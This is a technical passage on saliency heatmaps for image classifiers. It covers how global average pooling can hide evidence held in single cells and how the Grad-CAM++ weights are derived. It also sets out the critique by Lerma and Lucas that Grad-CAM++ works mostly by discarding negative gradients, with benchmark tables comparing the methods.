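Training may also leave some instances with weak responses. These classifiers usually learn by minimising $-\log p$, where p is the class probability, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the class score is $p-1$. Once a large dog has raised p to 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01, so training on that photograph does little to strengthen the response to the small dog beside it. Photographs of a small dog alone can make up for this, so the effect depends on the training set.

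A faint patch means different things in different architectures. At the last layer of a GAP network, it accurately shows that the cell added little to the score, so brightening it would improve coverage but reduce faithfulness. In VGG-16, it may mean that the evidence was weak or that averaging discarded strong evidence, and the heatmap looks the same either way. One way to check is to cover the dog and measure how far the score falls.

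### What the cells of GAP networks contain

Averaging can also hide evidence from a GAP network's prediction. If the small dog in the original example stood alone on the grass, the class score would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though the dog's cell would still be 8. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) investigated how often the mean dilutes evidence held in single cells in real classifiers.

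Karjauv applied each network's final linear layer to every cell separately, before pooling, which gives each cell a score for every class. For any one class, the grid of scores is the CAM map plus a constant. Karjauv recorded the highest-scoring class in each cell instead of displaying one class, so one grid could have "garden spider" in some cells and "spider web" in others.

The study treats GAP classifiers as a case of multiple-instance learning, in which a learner receives labels for bags of items but not for the individual items. The photograph is the bag, and each cell is an item, or "instance". The term can mislead because a single dog may cover many such instances.

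Karjauv tested five pretrained classifiers on ImageNet's validation photographs, all with GAP and a final grid of 7×7 cells. A cell counted as part of the object if any of it lay inside an annotated box. The percentages were:

| Network | Whole photograph classified correctly | Correct class in at least one object cell | Object cells with the correct class | Correct class in at least one background cell | Same, with the object covered |
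|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

In about 94% of photographs, the correct class had the highest score in at least one object cell, which is 10 to 15 percentage points above the accuracy for whole photographs. This fits the idea that averaging suppresses local evidence, but the cell test is also more lenient, because an object that covers 20 cells gives the network 20 chances to be right. When Karjauv allowed five guesses for the whole photograph, accuracy was between 94% and 97%.

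The gap was wider on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% of them the right class ranked first in at least one cell. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a correct cell counted even if it lay away from the object.

These results support the view that GAP networks hold class evidence at particular places, but they don't show that this evidence covers every instance. Karjauv merged multiple boxes in a photograph into one region, so a photograph of three dogs passed if one cell on one dog had the correct class. The share of correct object cells doesn't measure coverage either, because a box includes some background, and a cell where "Labrador" comes second to "golden retriever" counts as wrong even though it may be bright in the map for "Labrador".

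Karjauv also trained networks on artificial pictures with three to five symbols each, drawn from 20 classes. For each picture, the training label named just one of the symbols, chosen at random. A network that recognised every symbol could still only guess which one the label named, so its expected accuracy was

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right)\approx 26\%$$

A ResNet-18 reached about this accuracy, yet 94% of the cells that overlapped a symbol were assigned the class of a symbol in that cell. A small vision transformer had the same accuracy on whole pictures but only 63% on these cells. Karjauv attributes the lower figure partly to a light training recipe and doesn't treat it as a ranking of the two designs.

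The ResNet-18 result is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise several objects in different places from one label per picture. But no picture contained two symbols of the same class, so the network could separate them by class, just as Grad-CAM separates a dog from a cat. Two identical symbols side by side would have produced cells of the same class, with no boundary marked between the symbols.

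The last two columns of the table show that in Swin and MaxViT, which use attention, about 90% of photographs had the correct class in at least one background cell. Covering the object reduced this to less than 40%, which suggests that attention had spread information about the object into the background. The space between two dogs could therefore also have the class "dog", making the dogs harder to separate. In ResNet-50, the share fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

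Covering an object can itself change a model's predictions elsewhere in the image. In one photograph of a garden spider, covering the spider changed ResNet-50's prediction for some cells on the web from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider, and ResNet-50 correctly predicted "spider web" for those cells. Placing the same cover on this spiderless picture changed some of them to "garden spider" again, so the cover itself seems to have caused the change. This is only one photograph, but it is a reason for caution about small changes in any test that covers a dog to see how much it mattered.

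ImageNet classifiers also have no class for background, so every cell gets the name of some object. Karjauv tried discarding cells with weak scores. In ConvNeXt, one such filter reduced the share of photographs with the correct class in the background from 55.2% to 45.4%, but the share of correct object cells also fell, from 58.3% to 54.1%.

The exact link between cells and photograph also depends on having a single linear layer after the pooling. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with three layers there, separated by ReLUs. Accuracy for whole photographs rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells classified correctly fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. This may be because the extra layers relied on combinations of features from different parts of the object, which no single cell contains. VGG-16 has no GAP, but its fully connected layers can also combine evidence from different positions, so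 a cell there need not have a meaningful score of its own.

### Several findings on one X-ray

Missed instances matter in medicine, where a patient may have several lesions. A classifier with one output for "lung lesion" produces one map for all of them, and a large lesion can make a small one look like background. In 2022 Saporta, Rajpurkar, Lungren and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays, including lung lesions. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the heatmaps consistently did worse than radiologists at finding the abnormalities. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team as saying that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

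This overall result doesn't isolate the problem of multiple instances. A heatmap can miss a radiologist's outline because its grid is too coarse, because a second lesion is too faint, or because the network relied on something outside the lesion. A test of coverage would have to count how many of each patient's lesions the map highlights. Even a map that highlighted them all would not show how much each one contributed to the diagnosis.

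## How does Grad-CAM++ weight the gradients?

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradient with a weighted sum, in which every cell of every feature map has its own weight, written α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues posted the method in 2017 and presented it at the WACV computer vision conference the next year. They intended the new weights to bring back objects that they thought averaging leaves out.

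### Equal weights for unequal footprints

In the Grad-CAM++ paper's 80-cell example, three feature maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and each has a value of 1 and a derivative of 1 in every active cell. Grad-CAM still gives them different weights: 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues fix the problem in the example by dividing each derivative by the sum of the derivatives in its feature map. The first map then has fifteen derivatives of 1/15, the second has four of 1/4, and the third has two of 1/2. Each set sums to 1, so all three maps get the same weight and appear equally bright.

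As a general rule this would go too far. Positive derivatives divided by their own sum always add up to 1, so a channel that barely affects the class score would get the same weight as one that dominates it. The heatmap would lose most of what makes it specific to a class. The general form of Grad-CAM++ leaves the α's open:

$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

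Here Y is a smooth, increasing function of the class score $S^c$, and the ReLU discards negative derivatives. The formula reduces to Grad-CAM if we set Y to $S^c$ and every α to 1/Z, and remove the ReLU.

### Solving for α

The derivation starts from CAM's equation, in which the channel weights and the feature maps together reproduce the score:

$$Y=\sum_k w_k\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

This holds in a GAP network when Y is the class score, apart from constants. For other networks it is an assumption. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute their own expression for $w_k$, leaving out the ReLU for the moment:

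$$Y=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{a,b}\alpha^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Big)\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)$$

They then differentiate both sides with respect to the value in one cell, $A^k_{ij}$. The right-hand side is a product, so it contributes two terms:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\sum_{a,b}\alpha^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}+\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}$$

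The first term arises because raising the cell's value raises the feature map's total, and the second because it may also change the derivative at that cell.

The unknown α's still appear in a sum over all cells, so they differentiate once more. The first term leaves α times the second derivative. The second term leaves the same again, plus α times the third derivative and the map's total:

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}=2\alpha^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)\,\alpha^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}$$

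Only one α remains, and solving for it gives

$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\Big(\displaystyle\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Both differentiations treat the α's as constants and ignore any effect that one cell's value has on the derivative at another cell. Lerma and Lucas (2022) dispute these simplifications in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*.

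### Why Y is an exponential

If Y were the class score itself, this formula would fail for most of the networks it was meant for, because α would be 0/0. ReLU, max pooling and fully connected layers make a network piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay active, the class score is a linear function of the feature maps, so its second and third derivatives are zero.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by setting $Y=\exp(S^c)$. Write g for the first derivative of the class score at one cell, $\partial S^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$. Since the second derivative of $S^c$ is zero, each further differentiation of the exponential only brings down another factor of g:

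$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=e^{S^c}g,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}=e^{S^c}g^2,\qquad \frac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}=e^{S^c}g^3$$

The factor $e^{S^c}$ appears in every term of α and cancels:

$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big)g^3}$$

A single backward pass is therefore enough, because it gives g for every cell and the remaining steps are squaring, cubing and adding. Computing true second derivatives would generally take about one extra pass for each value in the layer, and VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 values. The page for the Python library *grad-cam* (2026) describes Grad-CAM++ as using "second order gradients", which is accurate for the derivation, but the practical formula contains only powers of the first-order gradient.

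The channel weight also contains the factor $e^{S^c}$, which comes from the derivative of Y. This factor multiplies every channel equally, so it disappears when the software rescales the map. Lerma and Lucas recommend leaving it out and using g directly, because exponentials grow fast enough to cause numerical problems. In single-precision arithmetic, $e^{S^c}$ overflows when the class score exceeds about 88.

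Some newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function. When such a function lies between the chosen layer and the class score, the score's second derivative may not be zero, so the short formula is only an approximation.

### The softmax variant

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow Y to be the class probability p. Softmax is smooth, so the higher derivatives exist, but they involve every class. Let $g_m$ be the derivative of class m's score at the cell and $p_m$ that class's probability. The second derivative is

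$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}=p\left[(g-\bar g)^2-\sum_m p_m(g_m-\bar g)^2\right],\qquad \bar g=\sum_m p_m g_m$$

The last sum is the variance of the derivatives across classes. Calculating it directly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier, which removes the main convenience of the exponential.

People sometimes backpropagate from the probability and still use the short formula. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM programs that do this, and they point out that the raw scores may be hard to get when someone else supplied the model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' published script for a video classifier backpropagates from the network's softmax output, then multiplies powers of that gradient by the exponential of the probability. The derivation of the short formula doesn't cover probabilities, because they are not piecewise linear in the feature maps.

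### The procedure

To make a Grad-CAM++ map for one class:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the class score before softmax.
2. Backpropagate from that score to the feature maps, which gives g for each cell of each channel.
3. Add up the values in each feature map.
4. Compute α for each cell from the short formula. Where g is zero the formula gives 0/0, so set α to zero.
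5. Replace negative values of g with zero, multiply each g by its α, and add up the products over the cells of each channel. The sum is the channel weight.
6. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight. Apply ReLU, rescale the result and enlarge it to the size of the image.

The convention in step 4 does not affect the map, because a cell with a zero derivative adds nothing to the weight whatever its α is.

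The ReLU in step 6 usually has no effect either. If the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, their totals cannot be negative, so α is positive wherever g is positive. Every channel weight is then zero or more, and so is every cell of the map.

### How far the formula evens out the footprints

Dividing the top and bottom of the short formula by g² makes its behaviour easier to see:

$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

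For a positive derivative, α lies between 0 and ½. It is close to ½ when the product of the derivative and the feature map's total is small, and it shrinks as that product grows.

In the 80-cell example, a map that is active in n cells has a total of n. If the derivative is g in each of those cells, the channel weight is

$$w=\frac{n\,g}{2+n\,g}$$

For g = 1 the three weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. They are much closer together than Grad-CAM's, though not equal, and how close they come depends on g. The table gives each map's weight as a percentage of the first map's:

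| Active cells | Grad-CAM | Derivatives divided by their sum | Grad-CAM++, g = 0.01 | Grad-CAM++, g = 1 | Grad-CAM++, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 27 | 100 | 28 | 76 | 97 |
| 2 | 13 | 100 | 14 | 57 | 92 |

As the derivatives grow, Grad-CAM++ approaches the equal weights of the simple repair. When they are small, it hardly changes the balance between the three maps, and the smallest stays at 14% of the largest. Multiplying every derivative by the same number can therefore change a Grad-CAM++ map considerably, although it has no effect on a rescaled Grad-CAM map.

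The video script divides all the gradients by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared gradient) before it computes the powers, a step that isn't in the derivation. If the gradients are small, this makes them larger and pushes the α's away from ½.

Evening out the weights improves coverage by discarding some of the information in the gradient. When the product is much larger than 2, α is roughly 1 divided by that product, and g cancels out of α × g. The channel weight then depends on how many cells have a positive derivative and on the feature map's total, but no longer on how strongly the class score responds to the channel.

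### A GAP network no longer gives the CAM map

At the last convolutional layer of a GAP network, the derivative for channel k is $w_k^{\text{CAM}}/Z$ in every cell, where $w_k^{\text{CAM}}$ is the weight in the final linear layer. Multiplied by the feature map's total, it gives the channel's contribution to the class score, $c_k$. For a channel with a positive weight, Grad-CAM++ therefore computes

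$$w_k=\frac{w_k^{\text{CAM}}}{2+c_k}$$

So the more a channel contributed to the score, the more Grad-CAM++ reduces its weight relative to the others.

In the example with two dogs on a 4×4 grid, the large dog's channel contributes 2.0 to the score and the small dog's 0.5, and both have a linear-layer weight of 2. Grad-CAM++ gives them weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/2.5 = 0.8. Each channel has the value 4 on its dog, so the map is 2.0 on the large dog and 3.2 on the small one. Grad-CAM correctly showed the two dogs equally bright, since each dog cell added 0.5 to the score. Grad-CAM++ instead makes the small dog 1.6 times as bright as the large one.

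ResNet-50 spreads a class score over 2,048 channels, so a typical contribution is probably far below 2 and the distortion probably much smaller than in this three-channel network. But any distortion makes the account of the score less exact. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the α's to correct an average over uneven gradients, and the α's have no unevenness to correct at this layer because its gradients are even.

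The correction also applies to any small activated region, even one that isn't part of an overlooked object. If a dog lead fills one cell and slightly raises the score for "dog", its channel also gains weight relative to the large dog's channel.

### Dropping the negative gradients

Lerma and Lucas explain that negative derivatives are usually ignored because they tend to mark features of another class, such as a cat when the map should show the dog in the same picture. Grad-CAM++ depends heavily on this step, since it did much worse without the ReLU in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own test.

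Grad-CAM also uses a ReLU, but applies it at the end, after adding together each cell's evidence for and against the class. Grad-CAM++ removes negative derivatives before computing the channel weights, so they do not contribute to the map.

This can rescue a dog that averaging had erased. In the earlier example with a single fully connected layer, the small dog's channel had a derivative of 0.5 at the dog, but small negative derivatives elsewhere pulled the average below zero. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the 0.5. The feature map's total is 4, so

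$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2+0.5\times4}=0.25,\qquad w=0.25\times0.5=0.125$$

The dog reappears on the map, and rightly, since the negative weights had no effect on the score.

In other cases, the negative derivatives reflect evidence that the network did use. Suppose a GAP network computes its "dog" score with a weight of 2 on a fur channel and −3 on a cat-face channel. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the fur channel is 3 on both animals and the cat-face channel is 3 on the cat. The CAM map is 2 × 3 = 6 on the dog and 6 − 9 = −3 on the cat, so Grad-CAM shows only the dog. Grad-CAM++ gives the cat-face channel a weight of zero, which leaves only the fur channel, so the "dog" heatmap is as bright on the cat as on the dog.

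The same omission can improve coverage. In the earlier example of a cat in front of the small dog, Grad-CAM++ ignores the cat channel that cancelled the evidence for the dog, so the dog stays visible. A viewer who wants to find all the dogs will prefer this map, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why the "dog" score was low, because it leaves out what lowered the score.

### Which missing objects can come back

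In the notes to their code, Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that Grad-CAM++ localises objects better, in the sense of covering them more fully, whether the image contains one object or several of the same class.

The α's can improve coverage only through the channel weights. The formula computes a separate α for every cell, but step 5 adds the products into a single weight per channel, and only that weight is used in the map. A large α at one cell therefore brightens every cell in which that channel is active, not that cell in particular.

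Grad-CAM++ can therefore brighten a faint dog relative to a bright one only if the two activate different mixtures of channels. When the small dog is faint, its channel has the value 0.5 instead of 4, and Grad-CAM shows it at 12.5% of the large dog's brightness. The channel contributes 0.0625 to the score, so Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of 2/2.0625 ≈ 0.97, compared with 0.5 for the large dog's channel. This raises the small dog to about 24% of the large dog's brightness, above the 15% and 20% thresholds for drawing boxes.

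Now suppose both dogs activate the same channel, with a value of 4 on the large dog and 0.5 on the small one. Whatever weight the channel gets, the small dog stays at 12.5% of the large dog's value. Two dogs of the same breed, seen from the same side, are close to this case. Similarly, for parts of one object, Grad-CAM++ can bring out a snake's tail if the tail has its own channels, but not if it only weakly activates the channels that respond strongly to the head.

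Grad-CAM++ doesn't separate instances, because it still makes one map from one "dog" score, on the same coarse grid. If the extra brightness fills the gap between two dogs, the map may show one patch where Grad-CAM showed two.

### Averaging over noisy copies

*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) combines Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad, a technique from Smilkov and colleagues that averages over copies of an image with random noise added. It averages the first, second and third derivatives separately across the noisy copies, then uses those averages in the formulas for α and the channel weight. In a piecewise linear network, noise can change the derivatives by switching some units on or off, so averaging makes the result depend less on which units were active for the original image. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

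Omeiza and colleagues' software can also restrict the map to chosen channels, or to chosen cells within a channel. Their published pictures use VGG-16's last convolutional layer and five noisy copies of each image. They report sharper maps that cover more of the object, including more of a water bird's legs. They judged this by eye on a few images and present no measurements of localisation or faithfulness.

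Their formula for the averaged α has the first derivative in the numerator, where the formula they quote from Grad-CAM++ has the second derivative. This may be a misprint, but implementing it as written would change the weights. With the exponential, α times the derivative would be $1/(2+g\sum A^k)$ instead of $g/(2+g\sum A^k)$, so channels with small positive derivatives would get the largest weights per cell.

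Smoothing makes no difference at the last convolutional layer of a GAP network, because the class score's derivative there is the same for every image, noisy or not. Averaging the exponential's first three derivatives multiplies each by the same factor, which cancels in α. If the feature maps come from the original photograph, Smooth Grad-CAM++ therefore produces the same map as Grad-CAM++ for a ResNet.

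## Is the second-order weighting what improves the map?

Grad-CAM++ makes two changes to Grad-CAM at once. It discards negative derivatives, and it multiplies the positive ones by the α's before adding them up. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present the α's as the main idea. Lerma and Lucas think that discarding the negative derivatives does nearly all the work. To check, they compared Grad-CAM++ with a simpler method that keeps the ReLU on the derivatives and leaves out the α's:

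$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

They call this Grad-CAM⁺, or Grad-CAM with positive gradients. They found it in existing software, where it was simply called Grad-CAM, so two programs called "Grad-CAM" can produce different maps of the same photograph.

### The α's contain no curvature

The short Grad-CAM++ formula, $\alpha=1/(2+g\sum A^k)$, contains only the feature map's total and the ordinary derivative $g$, which Grad-CAM also computes. It therefore doesn't measure the network's curvature, which is how fast its derivatives change, even though the term "second-order" suggests it does.

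The exponential behind this formula also determines how strong the correction is. Lerma and Lucas point out that $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is just as smooth for any positive constant λ and puts a factor of λ in front of $g\sum A^k$. Nothing in the derivation favours λ = 1. The table shows how λ affects two earlier examples, the 80-cell grid with derivatives of 1 in the active cells and the GAP network with two dogs. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

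| λ | Weight of the 4-cell map (15-cell map = 100) | Weight of the 2-cell map (15-cell map = 100) | Brightness of the small dog (large dog = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 27 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 21 | 1.07 |
| 1 (Grad-CAM++) | 76 | 57 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 97 | 92 | 3.1 |

When λ is close to zero, every α is close to ½ and Grad-CAM++ becomes Grad-CAM with positive gradients. As λ grows very large, the small dog's brightness approaches four times that of the large one, although each cell of either dog added the same amount to the class score.

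### What each change does in the worked examples

Applying the two changes one at a time shows that they have different effects. The third example below uses the network with a single fully connected layer, where small negative derivatives in empty cells made Grad-CAM erase a dog from the map.

| Example | Grad-CAM | Positive gradients only | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cells: weight of the smallest map relative to the largest | 13% | 13% | 57% |
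| GAP network: brightness of the small dog relative to the large one | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fully connected layer: weight of the erased dog's channel | −0.006 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The ReLU, which discards negative derivatives, doesn't change the 80-cell example because every derivative there is already zero or positive. Only the α's correct the uneven footprints, which are the problem Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out to solve. But the ReLU alone restores the erased dog. So if Lerma and Lucas are right, Grad-CAM++ improves on Grad-CAM mostly by fixing a different problem from the one it was designed to solve.

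### Objections to the derivation

The derivation of α starts from one equation, which requires the weighted feature maps to add up to the class's value Y. Lerma and Lucas object that one equation cannot determine so many unknowns, since every value in the layer has its own α. Almost any pattern of α's satisfies the equation once they are all multiplied by a suitable constant, and that constant disappears when the software rescales the map. Setting every α to ½ and scaling them this way also satisfies the equation, so the equation gives no reason to prefer the published formula.

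Chattopadhyay and colleagues got a single answer by differentiating the equation while treating the α's as constants, but their finished formula makes α depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held fixed, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x.

They also show that the differentiation leaves out terms even if the α's are constant. Changing one cell's value changes Y's derivative at other cells and in other channels, but the derivation keeps only the effect on the cell itself. The exponential makes this omission serious. For $Y=\exp(S^c)$ in a piecewise linear network, the missing second derivative between two cells is $e^{S^c}$ times the product of their two derivatives. In a GAP network, all cells of a channel have the same derivative, so each missing term within the channel has the same second derivative as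 the one kept. On ResNet-50's 7×7 grid, the derivation keeps one term out of 49, before counting the other channels.

Another objection is that the α's need not satisfy the equation they were derived from. Differentiating twice removes any linear part of Y, so two versions of Y that differ by a linear function get the same α's, but those α's cannot satisfy the equation for both. In the two-dog network, for example, the right-hand side of the equation with the Grad-CAM++ weights is 11.2 times Y.

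These objections are sound, but a formula with a faulty derivation can still produce useful maps, so whether this one helps has to be measured. Lerma and Lucas themselves think weighting each cell's derivative "may still be salvaged" with a better-justified formula.

### The α's in VGG-16 are nearly all ½

Lerma and Lucas computed the α's for VGG-16's last convolutional layer. For a sample image, the product $g\sum A^k$ mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which is small compared with the 2 in the denominator. They report α's of roughly 0.48 to 0.53, though the full range of products would give 0.47 to 0.56, a minor difference. They also found that most α's were close to ½ across 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble ImageNet's.

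If every α equals ½, each channel's weight is half the sum of its positive derivatives, and rescaling removes the half. The correction for small footprints then has almost no effect. In the 80-cell example, a derivative of 0.01 gives the largest map a product of 0.15, which is at the top of the range measured for the sample image. With derivatives that small, Grad-CAM++ barely changed the balance between the maps.

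However, these distributions count every cell equally, and the range for the sample image leaves out outliers. A few channels with large derivatives and large totals may dominate a heatmap, and those are the channels whose α values fall furthest below ½. Based on the distributions, Grad-CAM++ and the simpler method probably produce similar maps, but establishing this would require comparing the maps themselves.

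Some α's were far from ½. The extremes were −83.78 and 42.94 on the sample image, and about −1.4 million and 559,000 over the 10,000 photographs. This happens when the product is close to −2, which brings the denominator close to zero. Lerma and Lucas call the computation numerically unstable and see no reason to give a cell such enormous importance.

The instability matters less than it appears from these numbers. After a ReLU, the product is negative only where the derivative is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards those cells. In the cells it keeps, α never exceeds ½.

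That protection disappears if the software takes the feature maps before the ReLU, where their totals can be negative. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) tested both positions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It measured average drop, the average percentage of the class probability lost when the network sees only what the heatmap highlights, so lower is better. For Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, the average drop was 22.44% with the layer after the ReLU and 67.26% with the convolutional layer before it. Random channel weights scored 74.95% at the earlier position. Unstable α's are a plausible cause but can't be the whole explanation, because some methods without α's also did badly there.

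### Comparing the maps

To compare the methods, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, ran the result through VGG-16 and recorded the probability of the correct class. They divided each photograph's probability under one method by its probability under another, then averaged these ratios with a geometric mean, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. They used the 4,219 photographs for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5, so that its mistakes would not affect the comparison.

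Lerma and Lucas ran the comparison twice, with gradients of the class score before softmax and of the class probability after it. A ratio above 1 favours the method named first:

| Comparison | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive gradients only against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive gradients only | 1.06 | 1.01 |

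Both methods clearly beat plain Grad-CAM. Measured on a logarithmic scale, so that successive improvements add up, discarding negative derivatives accounts for about 70% of Grad-CAM++'s advantage in the first column and about 90% in the second.

The remaining 6% in the first column is small but probably not due to chance. The logarithm of the ratio had a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.41 across 4,219 photographs, so the mean is about ten times its standard error of about 0.006. The α's seem to help a little on this test.

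The same standard deviation implies that the two methods can differ noticeably on a single photograph. If the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of photographs have a ratio below 0.70 or above 1.60. This fits poorly with the paper's title, *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, but the abstract's wording, "practically equivalent", is fair for the averages.

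With gradients of the probability, the standard deviation was only 0.11, so the maps agreed much more closely. This may be because the probability can barely rise further when the network is confident, so its derivatives are small. The products $g\sum A^k$ in the formula for α are then small too, which keeps the α's near ½. But the derivation of the short formula doesn't cover probabilities, so the first column is the better test of Grad-CAM++ as published.

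### The test without the ReLU

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already tried the opposite experiment, keeping the α's and letting negative derivatives back in. They used VGG-16 on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. Besides average drop, they counted how often the class probability rose when the network saw only the highlighted region, and how often each version lost less probability than Grad-CAM on the same photograph:

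| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Probability rose (higher is better) | Wins against Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 28.54% | 21.43% | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.53% | 18.96% | 61.47% |
| Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU | 32.43% | 19.12% | 26.09% |

Without the ReLU, Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that positive gradients are critical, and Lerma and Lucas cite the result to support their own view. The middle column doesn't fit this explanation, since Grad-CAM had the best result there and removing the ReLU from Grad-CAM++ changed almost nothing.

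The experiment also has a flaw that neither paper discusses. If the α's were all close to ½, removing the ReLU would leave half the sum of all derivatives, which is Grad-CAM's weight up to a constant factor, and the two methods should have tied. But Grad-CAM did better on 73.91% of the photographs, so something in the α's must have made the maps worse.

The near-zero denominator is the likely cause, since the experiment restored the cells where α can become very large. Suppose a feature map has a total of 199. A cell with a derivative of 0.01 gets an α of 1/(2 + 1.99) ≈ 0.25 and adds 0.0025 to the channel weight. A cell with a derivative of −0.01 gets an α of 1/(2 − 1.99) = 100 and subtracts 1, which cancels the contributions of about 400 of the positive cells. If the product of the total and the derivative falls below −2, α becomes negative, and the negative derivative then counts as support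 for the class.

So the test shows that the published α's need the ReLU, but not how much harm negative derivatives do by themselves. Comparing Grad-CAM with the version that uses positive gradients isolates that harm better, because neither involves α's.

Selvaraju and colleagues had tried related changes in the original Grad-CAM paper. Taking the absolute value of every derivative lowered the localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 58.19%, though the maps looked slightly worse. They also tried blocking negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, instead of only at the last convolutional layer. One version, which also blocked gradients wherever the unit was inactive, lowered the error to 59.14% but made the maps less specific to the class. Another, which blocked only the negative gradients, raised the error to 83.95%, so discarding negative gradients does not reliably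 improve the maps.

### Other networks

Lerma and Lucas tested one network and called for comparisons on others. Cai's results provide one, although Cai set out to test a different method. The tables include LayerCAM, which gives each cell of a feature map its own weight, namely the derivative at that cell with negative values set to zero. At the layer just before GAP, where the derivative doesn't vary within a channel, LayerCAM is exactly Grad-CAM with positive gradients, apart from a constant. (For networks whose feature maps have no negative values, Cai lists the same map under another name, GradCAM-E.)

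Eleven of the twelve networks end in GAP. The average drop for six of them was:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Positive gradients only | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.73% | 19.84% | 19.86% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.84% | 14.26% | 14.27% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 18.27% | 18.96% | 18.92% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 24.95% | 30.58% | 30.42% |
| Swin-T | 31.89% | 32.23% | 32.34% |
| Swin-L | 33.91% | 33.20% | 33.31% |

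In all eleven, Grad-CAM++ and the version with positive gradients differed by at most 0.16 percentage points. This supports Lerma and Lucas's main claim well beyond VGG-16. Grad-CAM++ normally backpropagates from the class score alone. Cai added the logarithm of the class probability to the score, but did so for all the methods.

The other half of their result didn't carry over. Grad-CAM had the lowest average drop of the three in all eleven networks except Swin-L. This makes sense for networks with GAP, where the discarded derivatives mark evidence that lowered the score. Even on VGG-16, where some of those derivatives don't affect the score, Cai found that Grad-CAM++ had only a slightly lower average drop than Grad-CAM (22.44% against 22.67%), and the class probability rose less often.

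Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported the opposite order for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 28.90% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.36% for Grad-CAM. The two studies differ in the score used for backpropagation and perhaps in the exact layer, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

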